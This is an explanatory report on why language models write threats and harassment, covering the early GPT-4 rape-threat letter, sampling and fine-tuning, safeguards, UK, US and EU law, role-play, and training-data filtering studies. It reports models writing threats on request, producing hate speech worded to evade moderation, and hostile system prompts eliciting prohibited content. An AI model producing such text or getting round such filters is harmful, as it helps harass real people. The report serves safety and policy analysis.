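# Threatening and Harassing Messages Written by Language Models: Causes, Classification and Mitigation

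## The GPT-4 threat letter and how language models produce text

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Because the models learn from a vast collection of human writing, they can produce most kinds of documents that people write, including threats and harassment. A threat is a message that conveys an intention to harm its target or someone close to them. Harassment is abusive or unwanted conduct aimed at a particular person, and it is often repeated.

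A well-known early example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023. Testers asked an early version of GPT-4, in one line, for a very explicit letter threatening someone with gang rape, and it wrote one. The letter was complete except for blanks for the names of the recipient and sender. It announced a group assault, insulted the recipient in sexual terms and insisted that the threat was real. It contained no warning or hesitation, although the same version had added disclaimers to some other answers, such as those about suicide and mass killing. The public version apologized, declined the same request and offered help with another topic.

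OpenAI warned that its examples "are not zero-shot and are cherry picked", so this pair of replies does not show how often either version would have given the same reply. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a zero-shot prompt as one that gives instructions without worked examples. The testers may therefore have put other material before the request, or OpenAI may have used the term more loosely to mean that these were not first attempts.

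OpenAI had already trained the early version to follow instructions, with only minimal safety measures. The company left the base model (the model after its first and largest stage of training) out of the comparison because its expert testers found it hard to bring out the behaviour they were looking for with that model. The launch version also had failures. When testers asked for an antisemitic statement worded so that Twitter would not remove it, the launch version wrote a sentence expressing dislike of followers of Judaism.

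### From predicting words to writing a letter

The process that produced the threat letter is the one that produces a thank-you note. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the difference does not matter here.)

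The program writes by picking a word at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, computing new probabilities for the longer text and picking again. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. This random picking is called sampling, and it is why the same request can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a word other than the most likely one.

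The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each computed from everything before it:

P(reply | request) = P(w₁ | request) × P(w₂ | request, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | request, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first word of the reply and wₙ the last.

The probabilities come first from pretraining. The developer runs billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, through the model and has it predict each token from the ones before. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right token more likely. The model can learn how threatening messages usually go without being told what a threat is, because this helps it predict the next word of an abusive forum post or of a crime novel in which a stalker writes to his victim.

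A base model that has learned all this is still bad at doing what people ask. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a user asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model responded with a similar instruction about the theory of gravity. This is a reasonable prediction, since one exercise often follows another on the web. A base model that received the request for a threatening letter might likewise write the letter, add another writing task as if continuing a list, or produce a stranger's angry reply.

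Developers fix this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In instruction fine-tuning, they collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses and train the model to predict each response from its instruction. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rank replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training pushes the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. After both steps, the most likely continuation of a request is usually an attempt to fulfil it.

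Fine-tuning of this kind takes far less computation than pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The main RLHF run for the largest InstructGPT took 60, less than 2% as much, yet people who compared the two models' outputs preferred InstructGPT's 85% of the time. The most likely explanation is that GPT-3 already had most of the ability and fine-tuning made it easier to elicit. GPT-4 fits the same pattern, since OpenAI found that its base model and RLHF version did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions.

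The table below uses invented numbers to show how a request affects a model's choice of the next word. In each column, the model has just written "You will", and only the text before those words differs.

| Next word after "You will" | No request | After a request for a party invitation | After a request for a threatening letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| need | 12% | 14% | 3% |
| receive | 10% | 8% | 2% |
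| love | 4% | 30% | 0.5% |
| regret | 1% | 0.1% | 45% |
| any other word | 73% | 47.9% | 49.5% |

The model's parameters are the same in all three columns. The request for a threat raises the probability of "regret" from 1% to nearly 50%. Once the model has written that word, it becomes part of the context and makes threatening words more likely at the next choice too. The model produces a letter by repeating this step a few hundred times.

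The product rule also gives a simple picture of refusal, in which a model declines to do what the user asked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model trained only to follow instructions opens its reply to the request with "Dear" 90% of the time. Suppose training it to refuse makes an apology the usual opening and cuts "Dear" to 0.1%. Every letter that begins with "Dear" is now 900 times less likely, even if the probabilities of all its later words have not changed. Real training shifts many probabilities at once, and experiments are needed to find out how deep the change goes. But the picture agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that fine-tuning can modify a model's behaviour while capabilities from pretraining, including the potential to generate harmful content, "remain latent".

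A chatbot's operator can also add context through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages and usually hidden from the user. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long and includes a line about not encouraging self-destructive behaviour. Like the requests in the table, a system prompt changes the text on which the model bases its predictions, so it can also make harmful output more likely. OpenAI found that hostile system prompts could get the launch version of GPT-4 to produce content that the company prohibits.

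### Can it, will it when asked, and does it unasked?

The letter shows that the early GPT-4 could write a threat. Whether a model can do this is the easiest question to settle, because one letter is enough, however many attempts came before it and however carefully someone chose it for publication.

Whether a model writes a threat when asked depends on the wording of the request, the system prompt and chance in sampling, so its behavior is best described as a rate. If a model complies once in a thousand times, a tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, but ten thousand requests from the public will produce about ten letters. A single refusal from the launch version is therefore much weaker evidence than a single letter from the early version.

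Whether a model threatens people who never asked for a threat is a separate question. A model could write vicious letters on request but never threaten a user during an ordinary conversation. In principle, a model that reliably refuses direct requests might still become abusive late in a long and strange exchange.

In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, whether InstructGPT was more or less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instruction. The researchers gave both models sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 snippets from the web, and measured the toxicity of what the models wrote next. Toxicity includes insults and other hostile language as well as threats. The researchers scored the outputs automatically with Perspective API and had people rate outputs for 1,729 of the openings. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3. With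 no such instruction, the two were about the same. The human ratings agreed with both results. With an instruction to be toxic, InstructGPT scored as much more toxic than GPT-3 on the automatic measure.

So training a model to follow instructions had made it better at following them, whether they asked for respectful or toxic text. Whether InstructGPT was safer or more dangerous than GPT-3 therefore depended on what someone had asked it to do. The middle condition is only a rough measure of unasked abuse, because the researchers deliberately chose many openings that were already toxic, and a hostile half-sentence is itself a kind of request for more hostility.

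### Where a developer can intervene

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. In Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company describes work that runs from writing policies and influencing training to testing for harmful outputs, enforcing its rules in real time and looking for new kinds of misuse. For threatening and harassing text there are six main places to act:

- A developer can remove unwanted documents from the training data before pretraining, as OpenAI did with some erotic text for GPT-4.
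- It can train the model to refuse, which for GPT-4 meant rewarding refusals of harmful requests during RLHF.
- It can change the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way to each prediction, in order to shift its behaviour while it writes (a technique called steering).
- The developer or the chatbot's operator can use the system prompt to rule out threats or to set a tone.
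- Either can run a moderation classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or replies by category of harm so that software can block them or staff can review them.
- A company can act against accounts: OpenAI warns, suspends or bans users who repeatedly ask for prohibited content, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises businesses that build on Claude to take similar steps with their own customers.

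These measures differ in how precisely they can be tailored to a particular use. OpenAI gives the example of the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be acceptable in a story. A change to the model affects both uses, whereas each operator can write a system prompt or set a filter to suit its own users.

They also differ in who controls them. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the person running it writes the system prompt and decides whether to have a filter. There may be no account to suspend. The only protection that comes with the download is whatever the original developer did to the data and the model, and further training can weaken that protection.

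### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Laws, company policies and developers' reports are good evidence of what a legislature or company prohibits and what a company chose to disclose. The GPT-4 letter is evidence of this kind. It shows that the model could write a threat and documents a change between two versions, but OpenAI chose the example.

Studies of training data can measure how much abusive text a model learned from, but they cannot by themselves link a particular passage to a particular reply. Training experiments provide stronger evidence about causes, because researchers can train otherwise similar models with and without one element of the training and compare the results. Findings from a small experimental model may not hold for a commercial one, however. Researchers can also measure activity inside a model to identify patterns of activation that accompany refusal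 or abuse. If altering such a pattern changes the behaviour, they have good reason to think that the pattern helps produce it.

Tests with prompts measure a model's compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that it fulfils. This rate is direct evidence of what the model will do when asked, but it depends on the requests chosen and how the replies are graded. Tests of filters use labelled text to count the threats that a classifier misses and the harmless messages that it flags.

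Evidence of abuse that users did not ask for has to come from real use. A well-documented case from a deployed chatbot proves that such abuse happened outside the laboratory, but it does not show how many conversations passed without incident. Surveys and collections of chat records can supply that number, but surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report, and chat records depend on which conversations a company or its users release and how accurately researchers identify the abusive ones.

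## How threats and harassment are defined

The letter from the early GPT-4 threatened a crime, insulted its recipient, used sexual language and described an assault. Laws and company policies treat these separately. Whether a text is illegal, against a company's rules or acceptable can depend on which of these things it does, to whom, and, at least in law, what somebody was thinking at the time.

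### Six kinds of text that overlap

A threat conveys an intention to harm, as in "I am coming to hurt you." "I hope somebody hurts you" is a hostile wish, although a person who gets it from a stranger at midnight may reasonably take it as a threat. An insult, such as "You are a worthless writer," belittles someone and becomes a threat only if the sender adds what they intend to do about it.

Harassment is defined by conduct, and often no single message is harassment by itself. Twenty insults to the same woman in a week can amount to harassment, and so can twenty friendly messages after she has told the sender to stop. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sex. The antisemitic sentence that testers got from the launch version of GPT-4 was hate speech, but it threatened nobody and had no individual target.

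Sexual content describes sexual acts or aims to arouse. A rape threat may contain as little as one word of it, and a love scene full of it is not a threat. Depictions of violence, such as those in crime novels, war reporting and history books, describe harm without directing it at anyone.

One message can belong to most of these categories. A rape threat to a journalist that also abuses her for being a woman counts as a threat, an insult, hate speech and arguably sexual content. If it is the tenth that week, it is also part of a harassment campaign.

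### What the criminal law requires

In the United States, the First Amendment protects much abusive speech but not "true threats", serious expressions conveying that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). According to the opinion, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages between 2014 and 2016 to a local singer he had never met. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he opened a new account. Some messages were mundane ("Good morning sweetheart"), others suggested that he was watching her, and a few told her to die. She stopped walking alone, turned down invitations and cancelled performances.

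Colorado convicted Counterman under a stalking law by showing that a reasonable person would have found his messages threatening. The state did not have to show that he was at all aware they could be read that way. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the defendant consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his messages as threatening violence.

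Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, wrote that a statement can be a threat because of its content alone, whatever the speaker had in mind. But if the state could punish people for threats they did not know they were making, she reasoned, others would avoid lawful speech for fear of a mistake. She therefore required the state to prove recklessness. She did not require proof that the speaker wanted to frighten anyone, because threats do real damage and a stricter standard would make them harder to prosecute.

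Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that some mental state was necessary but objected to defining threats without reference to intent, because she thought threatening someone had traditionally meant doing so on purpose. She gave the example of a high school student who sends another student violent song lyrics without thinking how they will come across. She also thought the Court should have ruled only on stalking, where recklessness was clearly sufficient, and not decided the harder case of a single threatening statement.

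Section 181 of the United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, makes it an offence to send even a single message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm. The sender must either intend someone who encounters the message to fear that the threat is real, or be reckless about whether they will. That person need not be the target, and the threat can be of violence by a third person. 25 Bedford Row, a barristers' chambers, lists the forms of serious harm as grievous bodily harm, rape, assault by penetration and serious financial loss. The maximum sentence is five years. GPT-4's letter would have fallen within this offence if someone had filled in the blanks and posted it to a real woman.

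The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 is the main law on repeated conduct in England and Wales. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, summarizes its offences. Basic harassment requires a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two occasions, and carries up to six months in prison. A more serious offence, which carries up to ten years, applies when the conduct makes the victim fear violence on at least two occasions, even if the defendant made no explicit threat. A defendant can be guilty of either offence if he ought to have known the effect of his conduct, even if he sincerely believed that his attentions were welcome.

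A third British offence matters for chatbots because it requires no victim and, as McGlynn and colleagues point out, nobody has to receive the message. Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime to send a grossly offensive, indecent, obscene or menacing message over a public electronic network. The sender must have intended the message to be of that kind or known that a reasonable person would see it that way.

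European Union Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women and domestic violence requires member states to make cyber harassment a crime by June 2027. The definition covers several kinds of intentional conduct. One is repeatedly threatening a person online with criminal acts, in a way likely to make them seriously fear for their own safety or that of their dependants. Another is joining with others to publicly threaten or insult a person, where this is likely to cause serious psychological harm.

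### When a model wrote the words

All these offences assume a person who communicates and who has, or should have had, some awareness of the effect. That assumption holds if a man asks a chatbot for a threatening letter and sends it. Section 181 concerns sending a message, so it does not matter that a program chose the words. McGlynn and colleagues similarly conclude that in stalking and harassment the user commits the crime, as the principal offender.

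The company behind the chatbot could be guilty as an accessory to the user's crime, but an accessory in English law must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know its essential elements. A firm that built a chatbot specially for stalkers might meet this test. For general-purpose chatbots, McGlynn and colleagues make a narrower argument, which applies when a provider learns that many people are getting personalized stalking advice from its service and does nothing. Courts have held that someone who creates a danger must take reasonable steps to counteract it, that failing to act can count as assistance, and that they may find intention where a person foresaw a result as virtually certain. A prosecutor would need to combine all three principles against a company, which would be difficult.

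If a chatbot threatens its own user unprompted, there is no human offender for the company to assist, so the company would have to be the principal offender. A chatbot is not a legal person, and McGlynn and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to look for a guilty mind in a program. Prosecutors also cannot easily treat it like an employee whose acts bind the firm, because the wording of these offences suggests that Parliament meant liability to be personal. They would have to rely on the "identification doctrine", under which a company is guilty only if someone senior enough to be its "directing mind and will" committed the offence. There may be no such person in a large company, where an abusive chatbot results from dozens of decisions by different teams.

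American prosecutors would face a similar difficulty. Under *Counterman*, recklessness means consciously ignoring a risk. But the case concerned a man's own messages, so it offers little help in deciding whose awareness would count when a company's software produced the threat.

UK law has changed since McGlynn and colleagues completed their analysis on 9 March 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to the UK government. *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, explains that the Act makes a company liable for any crime that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Previously this rule covered only certain economic crimes. Prosecutors can therefore consider more people than the few at the very top. They still have to find one manager who committed the whole offence, including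 its mental element, and cannot establish recklessness by combining defensible choices made by several people.

It is less clear whether the Act also made it a crime to supply a dangerous chatbot. Two law firms describe such an offence, Wiggin and Clyde & Co, the latter in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks*. But RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), published six weeks after Royal Assent, still describes the offence as a proposal that the House of Lords had approved in March. The government's December 2026 announcement mentions only a power to make regulations. Because these accounts conflict, it would be unwise to treat the offence as law.

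The Online Safety Act places duties on search services and on services where users can encounter one another's content. The government's *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that a chatbot falls outside both groups if it draws only on its underlying model and has no sharing feature. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on using its new regulation-making power to close this gap (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year. Once a service is fully covered, its provider will have to assess the risk that it produces illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom, the regulator, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

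A duty of this kind removes the need to find a guilty manager. Intent may still be a problem, because the duty applies to illegal content, and under section 181 a threat is criminal only if its sender had a certain state of mind. The regulations, or Ofcom's guidance on them, may need to explain when words that nobody intended count as illegal.

Victims can also sue, which may be an easier route. The Court of Appeal found that British Gas could be liable for harassment after a former customer received a series of threatening letters, apparently because of a fault in the company's computer system. McGlynn and colleagues see this as a possible precedent for chatbots, though they expect claimants to struggle to prove what a provider knew or ought to have known. The comparison works well for a companion app that keeps sending threatening messages after the user has asked it to stop, but much less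 well if the user spent an hour steering the conversation towards threats.

McGlynn and colleagues would prefer a new crime of "dangerous deployment", modelled on dangerous driving, which is a crime even if it does not cause a crash. A company or person would commit dangerous deployment by making a chatbot available when there was a substantial risk that it would generate certain content, including content that seriously harms a user or helps a user commit specified crimes. Prosecutors would not need to prove intent to threaten or harass. Defendants could avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps, such as testing the chatbot before release and fixing problems afterwards.

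### Company rules and hazard lists

A filter can block a sentence without punishing anyone, so companies have less reason to consider states of mind. OpenAI's moderation service, which developers can run on any text, has one label for harassment and another called "harassment/threatening". The definitions for its 2024 version describe harassment as text that expresses, incites or promotes harassing language towards any target. The threatening label is for harassment that also includes violence or serious harm. A similar pair of labels covers hate directed at protected groups, and other labels cover sexual content and depictions of violence.

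This use of "harassment" is much broader than the legal one in that a single nasty remark can count, whereas the 1997 Act requires at least two occasions. It is also narrower in that it can miss messages that look harmless. "Good morning sweetheart" would pass any reasonable text filter, yet it was part of the evidence against Counterman. A classifier that reads messages one at a time can detect hostile language, but a single message usually doesn't reveal whether the contact is repeated or unwanted.

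OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, covers what the model itself should write. McGlynn and colleagues point to a clause that tells the model to avoid needlessly abusing, harassing or disparaging individuals "unless explicitly instructed to do so" in a context that does not violate other principles. They classify the clause as a low-level rule that users can override, and they question whether someone could invoke the exception through role-play or creative writing.

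The exception has innocent uses, since people ask chatbots for comic insults about themselves and novelists need convincing letters for their villains. The condition about other principles should also exclude a threat that the user plans to send. But the model has only the request to judge by, and a would-be harasser has a reason to describe his letter as fiction. How much protection the clause gives therefore depends on how well the model can tell these requests apart, which cannot be judged from the wording of a policy.

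Anthropic's usage policy focuses more on what customers do with the output. The September 2025 version forbids using the company's models to shame, intimidate, bully or harass people, or to coordinate such behaviour. It separately forbids sexually explicit content, including erotic chat.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, uses different categories in its AILuminate safety benchmark. Version 1.0, built in 2024, covers twelve hazards, with separate categories for violent crimes, sex-related crimes, hate and sexual content but none for harassment. Requests for threatening letters make up an unknown part of several categories, so a model's overall score is a poor measure of how often it would write one.

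A company's product might not follow the company's own rules. Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters, prohibits sexual harassment, pornography and graphic violence. But McGlynn and colleagues found no public document governing how the model should behave when a role-play turns abusive, and they concluded that the terms of service were "works of fiction" on violence against women.

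### Sorting by the chatbot's role

The same researchers propose classifying incidents into four types, based on the part the chatbot plays. They accept that one incident can belong to more than one type.

- In chatbot-driven abuse, the chatbot starts it without particular prompting, for example by sending sexual messages that the user does not want.
- In chatbot-enabled abuse, it helps a user to abuse someone else with advice, encouragement or ready-made text.
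- In chatbot-simulated abuse, it acts out abuse with the user in a role-play.
- In chatbot-normalising abuse, it excuses or endorses violence, as when a companion chatbot agrees with a misogynistic remark.

The GPT-4 letter would be chatbot-enabled abuse if a user had sent it to someone. Threats from a companion app to its own user would be chatbot-driven abuse. This distinction closely matches the one between writing a threat on request and threatening someone who never asked for one. The two types need different remedies. Better refusals help with the first, but in the second the user has made no harmful request for the model to refuse.

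The scheme's weakness is that its four types are not equally well established as harms. A woman who receives a rape threat has plainly been harmed, but it is disputed whether an adult who acts out an assault with a chatbot has harmed anyone. By classifying both as violence, the scheme settles that dispute by definition.

### One sentence in six settings

In each setting below, a chatbot writes the same sentence, in which the speaker tells a woman that he is coming to her house tonight to rape her. The legal entries apply the rules described above and assume that everyone in the role-play is an adult.

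| Setting | A criminal threat in the US or under section 181? | Other legal risk in England and Wales | McGlynn and colleagues' type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user sends it to a real woman | Yes, if he was at least reckless | Harassment, if he does it again | Enabled |
| A character says it in a novel | No | Very little | None |
| A lawyer quotes it in a court filing | No | Very little | None |
| A safety team uses it to train a classifier | No | Very little | None |
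| A user hears it in sexual role-play about an invented woman | No | Communications Act offence | Simulated |
| A user hears it in sexual role-play about a named real woman | Not while it stays private | Communications Act offence; data protection claim | Simulated, and enabled if he turns it against her |

A classifier that receives only the sentence has to label all six rows the same way, and under OpenAI's definitions the label should be "harassment/threatening". That label describes the words correctly in every row. It also correctly indicates a criminal threat in the first row, but it is misleading about this in the next three. The lawyer may represent the woman who received the threat, and the safety team needs thousands of such sentences to build the filter that would block them.

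The classification in the last row can change if the user posts the transcript on a forum where people know the woman. Someone who reads it there may fear for her, and section 181 does not require that the message reach her. Sotomayor likewise noted that a true threat need not reach its subject. According to McGlynn and colleagues, the woman might also have a data protection claim over the use of her likeness, even if the user never meant to frighten anyone.

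Company rules differ most on the role-play about an invented woman. Anthropic prohibits it under its ban on erotic chat. McGlynn and colleagues report that the published system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, places no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes, although xAI does forbid pornographic depictions of real people. Character.AI bans pornography but has no explicit rule about rape as an element of a story. Chub AI, which advertises itself as uncensored, distinguishes how users treat each other from how they talk to machines, and offers sexual violence as a standard category.

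### The dispute over role-play

McGlynn and colleagues object to the word "roleplay" because "play" suggests harmless fun. They argue that acting out rape with a responsive chatbot can desensitize users and let them rehearse abuse, and that a personalized, interactive scene may blur fantasy and everyday life more than ordinary pornography. They also worry that companies train later models on these conversations, so one user's scenario affects what the chatbot writes for others.

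A private role-play, however, has no recipient who fears for her safety. The user asked for the scene and can end it. Novels and films also depict rape, sometimes for arousal, and many of them are lawful. The report presents desensitization and rehearsal as risks of such scenes but doesn't measure either effect. Its legal analysis finds that civil claims are unlikely to succeed because the harm is mostly to society and there is no individual victim to bring the case.

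English criminal law does not clearly support either side. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 applies to material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to see it, and McGlynn and colleagues make a sound case that sharing an abusive character with other users could qualify. The Act is harder to apply to a private chat, because the user has published nothing to another person. McGlynn and colleagues suggest that the chatbot might count as corrupted if the company retrains it on the user's messages, but acknowledge that a court would have to be innovative to agree. Section 127 of the Communications Act fits private chats better because it does not require a human recipient.

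They cite *Perrin v UK* in response to the objection that such prosecutions would punish private fantasy. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a free-speech challenge to a conviction for publishing obscene material, even though the acts depicted were legal. It did so partly because anyone could see the images on a free preview page. The case therefore supports action against publicly listed characters much more than against a closed conversation.

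The strongest reasons for restriction therefore concern role-play that involves real people or that users share with others. For private scenes about invented adults, the argument depends mostly on whether they change how users treat women, an empirical question that no statute or policy document can resolve.

### Judging the text or judging its use

The practical argument for judging text alone is that a filter usually has little else to go on and cannot verify the user's stated purpose. Someone can also copy a threat out of a short story, change the name and send it within a minute. And a rule about words is easy to apply consistently and to test, because two reviewers can label the same sentence and compare results.

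An overly broad definition can harm people who have good reasons to work with threatening or abusive language, including victims who want help reporting a threat, lawyers, moderators and writers. It may also affect some groups more than others. Sotomayor warned that outsiders are more likely to misread the speech of religious and cultural minorities as threatening, and cited research on how people perceive rap lyrics. She was concerned about juries, but a classifier trained on human labels could learn the same mistakes.

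The argument for judging a message by its use is that a threat frightens someone when it reaches them, which is why the law of threats depends on communication. Judging use also catches abuse that a rule about text misses, such as repeated polite messages to someone who has blocked the sender four times. But use is very hard to judge, because a provider seldom sees what happens after the user copies the text. McGlynn and colleagues quote xAI's admission that models have too little context to reliably tell malicious intent from curiosity. xAI therefore has Grok refuse only when harmful intent is clear. The researchers reply that stalkers and harassers often word their requests ambiguously, so this rule will let many of them through.

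Neither approach works well by itself, but a provider often has more to go on than the sentence itself. A request that includes a woman's full name and workplace, or asks how to send the message anonymously, is very different from one that includes three chapters of a novel. Refusing to write a villain's threat delays a novelist, while writing one to a named woman may help someone terrorize her. A provider can therefore reasonably require less evidence of bad intent when a request identifies a real target, and more when it plainly belongs to a story, a legal case or a safety project.

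## What training data contains and what filtering changes

Refusals and output filters act after a request arrives, but developers can also act much earlier, by choosing a model's training text. If a model learns to write threats from examples in that text, removing the examples should help. Researchers have tested this idea by measuring the abuse in training collections and by training models on versions with more or less of it. Filtering makes models less abusive but has side effects, and in some experiments rewriting or labelling the abusive text worked better than deleting it.

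### Harmless openings, toxic continuations

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, the set of sentence openings that OpenAI later used to test InstructGPT. They took sentences from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit and scored each one with Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic. To get enough hostile material, they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, so the set is much more toxic than the web as a whole. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts were themselves toxic (a score of 0.5 or more) and 77,000 were not.

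Five models wrote 25 short continuations of each opening. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the harmless ones. Twenty-five attempts give a model many chances to fail, so even one that wrote something toxic only 2.7% of the time would reach 50% (1 − 0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.5). Still, nobody had asked these models for abuse. Some of the harmless openings that most often led to toxic continuations ended with an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase such as "full of", where a crude continuation is a reasonable guess about what comes next on the web.

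All five were early models without refusal training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on the same collection.

Gehman and colleagues then looked for the source of the toxicity. Of the roughly eight million web documents OpenAI used to train GPT-2, 4.3%, or about 340,000, scored as toxic. OpenAI had tried to avoid this by excluding links from offensive Reddit communities, but the collection still included at least 4,000 pages shared in a white-nationalist community that Reddit later banned. GPT-1, which was trained on novels, was the most toxic of the five models when given harmless openings, and 9.1% of sampled sentences from its training books scored as toxic.

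Comparing five models cannot establish a cause because the models differ in many ways. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers further trained two copies of GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents, using the least toxic documents for one copy and the most toxic for the other. The original GPT-2 had produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of harmless openings. That share fell to 23% in the copy trained on the least toxic documents and rose to 77% in the other. Preventing the original GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of profanities and slurs only reduced the share to 43%.

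### How developers filter text

The simplest filter deletes any document that contains a word from a list. C4, a widely used collection of web pages, was filtered this way with a public list of obscene words. The method takes little compute, but it ignores context. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran the same list on fresh web samples and found that it most often matched words such as "sex", "porn" and "nude". A second list, drawn from a hate speech database, often matched the phrase "married to". A threat such as "I am coming to hurt you" contains no obscene word and would probably pass both filters.

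A classifier can take more of the wording into account. People or another model first label a sample of documents, and the developer trains the classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier gives every document a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a program deletes documents that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless text. Perspective's documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

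OpenAI combined the two methods for GPT-4. It used its own classifiers and a word list to find documents that were very likely to contain inappropriate erotic content, and removed them before pretraining. It described no equivalent filter for threats or harassment. The erotic content filter may have caught some sexually explicit threats, but an early version of GPT-4 still wrote the rape threat. The filter was not designed to catch death threats.

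Practice may not have changed much since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes removing "not safe for work" material and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future. Many developers disclose less than that. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and listed ten models whose developers mention no filtering of harmful text, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral. (They also list GPT-4, which is a mistake.)

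Instead of deleting a whole harmful document, a developer can remove individual tokens from it, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes. A developer can also have a second model rewrite the document, or keep the document and label it as harmful.

### Less abuse, but worse recognition of it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured what filtering does to a model by training 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters. For the toxicity tests they removed documents that scored above various Perspective thresholds, then compared each model with one trained on the unfiltered collection. They tested how much toxic text the models wrote, how well they identified toxic text after fine-tuning for that task, and how well they answered questions on unrelated subjects. These are the results for C4, which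 they used without its original word filter:

| Perspective threshold | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| 0.95 | 98% | no change | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Filtering reduced toxic output, but even the strictest threshold, which removed nearly two-fifths of the data, only halved it. Performance fell little at looser thresholds. Some of the loss in question answering may come from having less data, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained a model on C4 with the least toxic 8% removed. It was better than the baseline at recognizing toxic text and answering questions, but it also generated 15.6% more toxic text.

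The word list did worse than the classifier. It removed 21% of C4 and cut toxic output by 26%. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed only slightly more data and cut toxic output by 35%, with the same loss of recognition.

In these experiments, filtering for toxicity reduced toxic output, but filtering for quality raised it by 7% to 11%. Many developers filter for quality by keeping the web pages that most resemble Wikipedia and published books. Books are well edited but contain plenty of swearing, sex and violence. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter on Wikipedia and found that it removed 15% of sentences but kept about nine-tenths of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

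One weakness of the toxicity results is that Perspective was used both to select the documents to remove and to score the models' output. A filtered model may have learned to avoid text that Perspective scores as toxic, which is not quite the same as avoiding abuse.

### Whose text the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier also examined whose mentions filtering removes. They took five samples of about 100,000 web pages each and identified the people named in them by matching the names to Wikidata. They then applied seven filters and counted the lost mentions. The obscene-word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from postcolonial countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. A profanity classifier removed 0.89% of mentions of Western women, about four times the rate for Western men.

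Pornography is part of the explanation. Pornographic actor was the most commonly removed occupation among Western women, though it was not among their five most common in the unfiltered sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such pages is not necessarily bad. But a word list cannot distinguish a pornographic page from an interview about abuse in the industry. Their method covers only people famous enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it provides little evidence about private individuals, who may be more likely to write about threats they have received.

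The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. A second classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the first one flagged, so a developer's choice of filter determines which harms are removed.

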